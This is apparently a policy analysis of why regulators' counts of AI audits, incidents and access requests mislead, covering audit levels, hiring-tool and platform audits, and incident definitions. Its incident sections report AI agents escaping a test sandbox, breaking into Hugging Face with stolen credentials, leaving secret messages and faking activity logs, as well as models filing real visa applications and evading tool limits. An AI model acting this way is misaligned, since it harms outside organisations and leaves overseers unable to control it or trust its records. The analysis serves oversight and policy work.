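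An AAL-1 auditor might truthfully report that, in three weeks of testing, the model gave no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two upper levels not yet feasible.

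Counting audits alone would encourage shallow ones. A budget of $3.6 million pays for twelve of the cheapest AAL-1 audits but at most three AAL-2 audits. If the regulator publishes only the number, the AAL-1 audits look four times as good.

The scale is still a proposal, and several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But a regulator could state a level beside every audit without accepting the scale's particular levels or prices.

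### How the count rises

The easiest way to raise an audit count is to audit systems that don't matter much. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, early versions for partners, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for examining the most visible or best-behaved of these and treating the result as a verdict on the company. Suppose a developer has 20 systems and commissions audits of its 12 consumer chatbots, but not of the internal agent that can rewrite its training code. All 12 audits could be accurate, but nobody outside the company would have examined the riskiest system.

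Narrow scope has the same effect within a single system. An auditor can test a model with its filters switched on without checking what happens if one fails, or examine a product's public interface while the company stores the model on poorly protected servers. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and exclusions, including any access the company refused.

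Repeat certificates also add to the total. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI hold accredited certificates under it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the standard's auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. Each renewal could count as another audit even if the auditor looked at the same processes as before.

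A small change to a model's filters or tools can also make an audit's findings out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when its assumptions no longer hold. A regulator that adopted this idea could publish the number of important systems with a valid audit, alongside the total number of such systems. One advantage over counting completed audits is that this figure could fall even in a year with many audits.

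Friendly auditors are harder to detect. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes first-party audits, which a company performs on its own products, from second-party audits by a customer or the customer's contractor and third-party audits by an ostensibly independent body. Some people apply the third-party label even to a consultant whom the company selects and pays. The paper cites conflicting accounts of an audit of the hiring software company HireVue by the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the publication of the results.

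Illinois bans the crudest form of influence, tying an auditor's payment to the result, but an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Financial auditing and similar fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below that limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and eventually a source of payment other than the audited company.

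Unpaid auditors have a similar problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access in future, as Bot Mutiny reports. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but this rule does not address their dependence on access.

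### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The best-documented audit requirement for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

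The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing the rate at which the tool selects members of one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 still meets the audit requirement, although it may have trouble under other discrimination laws.

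Employers also have much control over whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, weigh more than any other factor, or override conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

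In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to count the audits the law had produced by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no report may have ignored the law, used no automated tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this ambiguity. Nobody knows how many audits there should have been, so even an exact count would not give a compliance rate.

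A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for enforcement, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in about two years. When auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls about such tools did not reach the right place. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

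The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies under the same law and identified at least 17 potential cases. A fuller investigation might clear some of those employers, but most of the gap must come from how the reviewers looked and what they counted as a problem. A table of enforcement activity would have shown 32 reviews in either case.

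### The Digital Services Act's yearly audits

The EU's audits of large online platforms are broader and more expensive than New York's. Under the Digital Services Act, the auditor grades a platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. A platform whose report is not fully positive must explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. Many of the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, gave a negative overall opinion.

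These results are evidence against the simplest worry, that auditors chosen and paid by platforms would approve everything. But a platform that failed one minor duty gets the same overall grade as one that failed twenty important ones, so a count of negative opinions would be almost as uninformative as a count of audits. The grades for individual duties are much more useful.

The legal scholar Daphne Keller made a deeper criticism in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), arguing that rules of this kind push platforms to turn difficult decisions about speech into standardised processes that an auditor can check, whether or not the decisions improve. This is the same shift of effort towards measured tasks that Holmström and Milgrom described. Auditors have pointed out that the law is vague. For instance, it requires platforms to handle notices in a "timely" and "diligent" manner,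 but there is no agreed benchmark for either word, so an auditor may end up testing a platform against the platform's own definitions.

The audits have not made the platforms' figures consistent either. In the second half of 2025, after platforms had been through yearly audits, there were still large mismatches between their transparency reports and the public database.

### An audit with most of its best evidence removed

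METR's November assessment drew on far better access than any of these, but only part of its findings is public. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The published evidence centres on an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated had recently grown at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

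Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

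METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic cancelled this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. These details are in the published assessment but would not appear in a count of completed audits.

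An outsider reading such an audit can reasonably believe that METR saw extensive internal data, since the company itself announced that it had given METR "employee-like access". METR also disagreed with the company in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that needs the company's goodwill has little reason to invent such a disagreement, so this finding deserves more trust than an equally redacted endorsement would.

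The size of the acceleration is harder to verify. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check which one it chose. Readers who distrust METR's judgement have only the published evidence, and the benchmark index is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling.

Close observers of this work disagree about how much that matters. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators and companies cannot easily get away with hiring friendly ones. The November assessment by METR, where Cotra works, fell well short of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get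 the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold details from competitors, but a weaker one for withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators, with a redacted version for the public. The public would still have to trust somebody's judgement, but would no longer rely only on an evaluator whose access the company can withdraw.

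### What twelve audits can detect

Suppose a share p of a company's systems would fail a proper audit, and an auditor picks n systems at random. Each system passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For twelve audits and a failure rate of one in four, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.75^12, or about 97%. If one system in twenty fails, the chance is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The last two columns of the table come from Bodkin and colleagues, who use the formula to plan how many audits a company needs.

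| Share of systems that would fail | Chance that 12 random audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 90% chance | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 72% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 46% | 45 | 90 |

Twelve audits are quite good at revealing widespread failure but often miss rare failure. Even if all twelve come back clean, the failure rate could be fairly high. If 22% of systems were faulty, twelve random audits would find none of them about 5% of the time. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risks, where one dangerous system in a hundred may be enough to cause disaster. Twelve random audits would find that system only about 11% of the time.

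All of these figures assume that the audited systems are chosen at random. In a company with 100 systems, 25 of them faulty, managers who know roughly which ones are faulty could offer the auditor twelve others. The chance of finding a failure would then be zero, not 97%. If the managers knew less and the systems they offered had a failure rate of 2%, the chance would be 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. The formula still works, but p is now the failure rate of the company's shortlist rather than of all its systems, and no outsider knows its value. Keeping audit dates secret does not help if the company chooses which systems the auditor sees.

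An auditor may also have good reasons to avoid random selection. Choosing the systems that look most dangerous will usually find more problems, and it lets the auditor follow up on warning signs. But the results then exaggerate how common failures are across the company. Bodkin and colleagues would use random audits to estimate how common failures are, use targeted audits to look for the worst cases, and report the results separately, which seems the right solution.

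The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one team's carelessness affects everything it builds, four audits of that team are little better than one. In the extreme case, where a team's systems either all fail or all pass, twelve audits spread over three randomly chosen teams are equivalent to three independent audits. If a quarter of teams fail, the chance of finding a problem drops from 97% to 58%.

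Finally, an auditor can miss a fault. Let s be the chance that an audit of a faulty system detects the fault. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n. If a quarter of systems are faulty but a shallow audit detects only one fault in five, then sp = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the chance of finding at least one fault in twelve audits falls to 46%. The two reviews in New York suggest that s can be very low in practice. It may be lower still for AI models, because a model that can detect a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

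### Cheaper checks and cheaper documents

If audits cost a tenth as much, regulators could require many more of them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will make many compliance tasks cheap. AI agents could test other models for dangerous behaviour, watch for security incidents, compile transparency reports and handle correspondence with regulators. This would lower the cost of reaching any given level of safety and weaken the usual objection that strict rules burden small companies most. The paper suggests "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. Some duties would stay expensive, such as guarding a data centre, running tests that need human participants, or observing a compulsory six-month wait.

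The sampling formula supports part of this argument. With a failure rate of 5%, increasing the number of random audits from 12 to 120 raises the chance of finding a failure from 46% to 99.8%, provided that each automated audit is as good as the one it replaces. If each automated audit catches a faulty system only one time in fifty, the company can report ten times as many audits, but its chance of finding a failure falls from 46% to 11%.

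The effort needed to write a convincing document has probably fallen faster than the effort needed to inspect a system. A language model can draft a safety plan, a risk assessment and answers to an auditor's questions in minutes, whether or not anyone at the company has done the work they describe. Auditors have traditionally treated a detailed, coherent file as some evidence of care, partly because it took effort to produce, so a file produced without that effort is weaker evidence.

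Software development offers early evidence of what can happen to human checks when output grows. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code contributions to open-source projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. For contributions without detected AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line of code fell to less than half their earlier rate. Tracking only the share reviewed would not have revealed this decline. For AI-assisted contributions, comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate. This is what one would expect if people kept up the formal step but spent less time on it, though the code may instead have improved or the discussion may have moved elsewhere. Open-source projects also differ from frontier developers.

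Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which would be hard to pass with generated text. An outside auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help. If they cannot, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can. Nobody has tried this at a frontier developer, and the meetings would take up the time of scarce experts on both sides. A team could also pass the audit with a dangerous system, because it tests understanding rather than safety.

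Automation seems most promising where the auditor checks the deployed system using tests the developer has not seen, because lower costs then produce more evidence. Where the auditor only reads material the developer has produced, lower costs mostly produce more material, and an auditor who uses AI to read it may simply be processing one model's text with another. This is also a problem for automatability triggers. Paperwork is among the easiest duties to automate, so a law that waits for automation could bring its paperwork requirements into force before its inspections.

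## Counts of incidents

The hypothetical regulator's count of zero incidents could have four different causes. Little may have gone wrong. Companies may have failed to notice what did, or noticed it and found that it fell outside the legal definition. Or they may have known that the law covered it and did not report it.

A higher incident count doesn't reliably mean that a company is more dangerous. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and reports a tenth of them, while another has four and reports them all. The published figures are two and four, so the developer with far fewer incidents looks twice as bad. The counts depend on each company's reporting probability, the chance that it detects an incident, classifies it as reportable and reports it. Outsiders can at best estimate this probability.

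Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a lack of disclosures is weak evidence of a lack of incidents. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no incidents. Meta disclosed a breakout soon afterwards. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

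### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for openly available AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack came from agents running on its own models, one of them unreleased.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the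 attack to its testing.

If this was a "critical safety incident", OpenAI had 15 days to report it to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

The legal position is less clear-cut. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition that New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's safeguards or oversight. It leaves out deception that a test was meant to provoke, and it applies only if the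 deception points to "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, although some press accounts suggested it did. It covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

In July, it was uncertain whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted that month that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state official had given California's view 16 days before METR published these findings.

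Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited financial damage and fell far short of mass injury. They also object to the requirement itself, because nobody can tell whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk without investigating it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and the definition does not mention deception. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting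 under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to report any such incident "without undue delay".

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach caused any of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, raises the separate problem that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

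The same event therefore counts as one incident in the AI Office's files and none in California's. The difference between the two totals reflects the definitions and OpenAI's caution, and doesn't show whether AI was more dangerous in Europe. The European count also doesn't show that the AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

The EU's count is not reliably the higher one, either. In a separate case involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A count of formal reports would have omitted an incident that the regulator was already discussing with the company.

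### One episode or twenty applications

People who agree that an incident happened can still disagree about how many there were. For example, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 visa applications on a real form instead of a practice copy. The model filed one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

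A regulator could count the 20 applications the State Department received as one incident, because the model made the same mistake each time. It could also count two incidents, one for each period of testing, or 20, one for each application. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the same facts a fourth way, with the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of behaviour.

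The choice also affects the trend. If the regulator counts applications, incidents rose from one in the second quarter to 19 in the third. If it counts episodes by the date they began, incidents fell from one to none over the same period.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced the same choice in August, when it published one incident report about tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The report covered nine test runs, out of 43, in which the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Hugging Face breach could produce even higher counts, since about 700 agents joined the attack and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

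The right unit depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking whether a developer fixes its mistakes should count separate causes, since 20 applications with one cause need one repair, while someone assessing the burden on the State Department should count applications. A regulator can easily publish both, as "one episode, 20 applications", but a total without a stated unit has little use. The UK figures are more useful still because they include the total number of runs, 43, which shows that the model went out of bounds in about 21% of them.

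### Lowering a count, and inflating one

A developer has several ways to report fewer incidents without having fewer.

Anthropic described the October cases as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. That seems fair for one of the behaviours it listed, in which a model used a link-shortening service to get around a limit in one of its tools. But the developer made this judgement about its own model, and a less candid company could describe something worse in the same words.

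Anthropic's search for incidents shows how a count can depend on the effort put into looking. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million, and had its own model review those. It found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

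If Anthropic had stopped after the first scan, it would have counted three incidents. A wider search can only raise the count, so a company that expects punishment for each incident has a reason to search less. Any report on the first half of the year published in July would also have omitted the January case.

Companies can also delay reporting incidents they have found. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. In another case, agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI eventually filed an EU incident report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German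 wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot check whether the company reported "without undue delay".

**Splitting and merging.** Merging related events lowers a count directly, as the visa case shows. Splitting them can also lower it when the law sets a minimum size for an incident. California's catastrophe threshold, for example, applies to harm from a single incident. If a model's faulty code caused two outages a week apart, each costing $600 million, they would pass the $1 billion mark as one incident, but a company could stay below it by treating them as two.

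Most of the incidents described here took place during tests, before or apart from any sale. If Küsters is right about the exemption for testing, the EU's counts could miss many such incidents. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should instead cover more internal use, because a developer's strongest models are usually unreleased and it may run them with fewer safeguards.

Counts can also be too high. A developer may report everything because it fears a penalty for missing a report or wants to look candid. The regulator then has trouble finding the serious reports among the trivial ones. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had this problem when stricter rules on reporting data breaches took effect in May 2018. That September, a deputy commissioner said the office was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third concerned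 cases below the legal threshold. Similarly, if every use of a link shortener counted as an AI incident, a regulator could receive thousands of reports without learning anything useful.

### Systems that no frontier law covers

These problems all concern developers that the laws cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a summary of their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that New York's RAISE Act will miss a growing share of the danger because it identifies risky models by the money and computing power used to train them.

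Matias and Zhang's main example is a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. The original developer of an openly available model usually cannot see how people use it, so the developer has nothing to report. The user who released the worm has no duty to report it under the frontier laws and little desire to do so voluntarily.

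A related gap concerns AI agents, which combine a model with tools such as a web browser or access to a payment system. How dangerous an agent is depends heavily on its tools. A modest model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a very capable one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would therefore judge risk by autonomy, tool use and setting, and would collect reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They also want cheaper ways to report, since they think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

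This would bring in many more firms, most of them without a safety team, and their reports would probably vary a great deal in quality. But under the present arrangement, if harmful activity moves from a few large developers to thousands of users of open models, the official number of incidents could fall while the actual number rises.

### What crash reports for automated vehicles show

The nearest mature comparison is road crash reporting. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that occur while an automated system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

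NHTSA published its first totals in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, Honda for 90 and Subaru for ten. The Associated Press reported at the time that about 830,000 Teslas on US roads had such systems, compared with about six million Hondas. Tesla had therefore reported roughly 330 crashes per million equipped vehicles, about 22 times Honda's rate of 15.

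This gap does not show a difference in safety, because Tesla and Honda learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars send data to the company over a mobile connection, so Tesla often learns of a crash, and whether the system was on, without anyone reporting it. Honda said its reports relied on customers' unverified statements. If a Honda driver did not complain, Honda might never know about the crash. NHTSA warned that access to data affects who reports, that several companies may report the same crash, and that it had not adjusted the totals for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled. Some of the gap may still reflect how the systems perform or how much people use them, but the published totals are not enough to separate these explanations.

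In December 2024 Reuters reported that Tesla executives thought the rule unfair because they believed the company reported better data than its rivals and so appeared responsible for an outsized share of crashes. The argument is self-interested, but the logic is sound. A regulator that judges firms by raw counts rewards those that install fewer sensors. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide how much of their models' activity to log and search.

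NHTSA then changed which crashes companies had to report. From June 2025, they no longer had to report a Level 2 crash solely because a vehicle needed towing. For automated driving systems, minor crashes became reportable only above $1,000 of expected property damage. The deadline for reporting serious crashes also went from one day to five. If 30 of a manufacturer's 100 yearly reports had been required only because a vehicle needed towing, the new rule would cut its count to 70 with no gain in safety.

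NHTSA keeps the older records in a separate archive, and each record shows whether there was a tow, an injury or an airbag deployment. Analysts can therefore apply the newer rule to the older crashes and get counts that are at least roughly comparable. They could not do this with California's anonymised yearly summaries unless the state published similar details.

Incident reports can also be late or incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. A count can be correct even when a report behind it is misleading. In October 2023, after another car hit a pedestrian, a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck her too and dragged her along the road. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

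### Whether frequent reporting is a good sign

High incident counts might be reassuring if they reflect a willingness to report. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital nursing units and found higher recorded error rates in the better-led units, where she had expected fewer errors. A researcher who did not know those rates then observed the units and found that staff in the high-rate units talked more openly about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the records reflected willingness to report at least as much as the number of errors made.

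Eight units is a small sample, but larger studies of English hospitals point in a similar direction. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that hospitals with higher reporting rates also scored better on staff survey questions about safety culture, but found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates.

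*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) examined almost 5.9 million reports collected over a decade and again found no significant association between reporting rates and mortality. About 70% of the reported incidents had caused no harm. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims per bed. This offers some reassurance to a company worried about creating evidence against itself, though it doesn't show that the reporting prevented the claims.

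So frequent reporting is decent evidence that staff feel able to speak, but poor evidence that patients are safer. A regulator shouldn't set a target for the number of reports, because a hospital or an AI developer could meet it by filing trivial ones. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat these studies, since a correlation between reporting and safety across five or six companies wouldn't mean much.

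The mix of minor and serious incidents may be a more useful sign of whether a developer is looking for incidents than the number it reports. Serious failures seldom occur without smaller ones first, so a developer that reports a single disaster and nothing before it probably wasn't looking for incidents, while one that reports many minor events and few serious ones probably is.

### Near misses, investigations and safe harbour

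*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes changes that would reveal more of those smaller failures. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell which agent did what, plan repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also suggests trialling a safe harbour that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

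The case for independent investigation is strong. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Their report explains a good deal about the agents but little about the organisation that ran them. The faked logs are a good argument for the rule on preserving data, because investigators need at least one record that the agents could not alter.

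Near misses are harder to define. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes them in its working definition of an incident. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 describe a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. One engineer might apply "reasonably foreseeable" to every blocked attempt to reach the internet, while another might apply it only to attempts that nearly succeeded.

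The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and none turned out to contain a new case as serious as the four already known. A regulator that asked for every such signal would be overloaded. It could instead ask for full reports on near misses above a set severity and a yearly count of the rest. It should also keep near misses out of any figure used to judge compliance, because staff have a reason to stop noticing them once they count against the company.

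Cost is a weaker objection at present, because the state laws require very little, mostly a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light requirement can reasonably cover many more events. For heavier reporting, they suggest a brief notice followed by a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem, or periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. Independent investigations would cost far more, and GovAI would reserve them for serious cases.

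Legal exposure is the most difficult objection. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The European Commission's reporting template offers mild reassurance by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the statement doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

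The US aviation regulator goes further and normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a safety reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that reported a near miss, but not one that reported a breach like the one in July, which harmed another company.

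A broad safe harbour would be risky, because a company could file a vague report on every doubtful event just to gain protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), pairs protection for those who report with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Making protection depend on a complete account and preserved evidence would also help. Liability to the victims is a separate matter, and there is no obvious reason why Hugging Face should lose a claim because OpenAI reported the incident.

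### Changes since the breach

OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for a stronger SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In August 2026 it proposed extending the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company would define the relevant incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack.

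The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing its disclosure process. October's voluntary practices set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies that published them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with mandatory duties, reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to a draft from seven weeks earlier. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a breakout.

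The definitions now in use or under discussion would treat the two best-known episodes of 2026 quite differently.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | 20 visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | No, according to state officials | Probably not |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's amendment | Yes | Probably not |
| EU "serious incident" | OpenAI reported it, but lawyers dispute the duty | Doubtful |
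| Federal "control incident" (voluntary) | Very likely | Very likely |

Under OpenAI's wording, California's count would include the July breach. The count would probably still leave out the case of a model filing real government forms by mistake, because the State Department's website was open to the public and the model had no security controls to bypass.

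## Counts of access requests

The invented regulator from the first section reported that companies had granted 27 of 30 researcher access requests. In compliance reports, "access request" can mean a request from researchers, auditors or regulators for data or model access so that they can check what a company is doing, or a request from police or intelligence agencies for data about the company's users. A 90% grant rate makes a company look open in the first case, but in the second it may mean the company hands over its users' data too easily, so a total that mixes the two is meaningless.

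### How researchers request data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the most developed procedure for researchers to request data. It also lets authorities demand data from the largest platforms and search engines, as van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. Researchers can request data only to study "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They apply directly to the platform for public data, but need approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, for data that only the platform holds.

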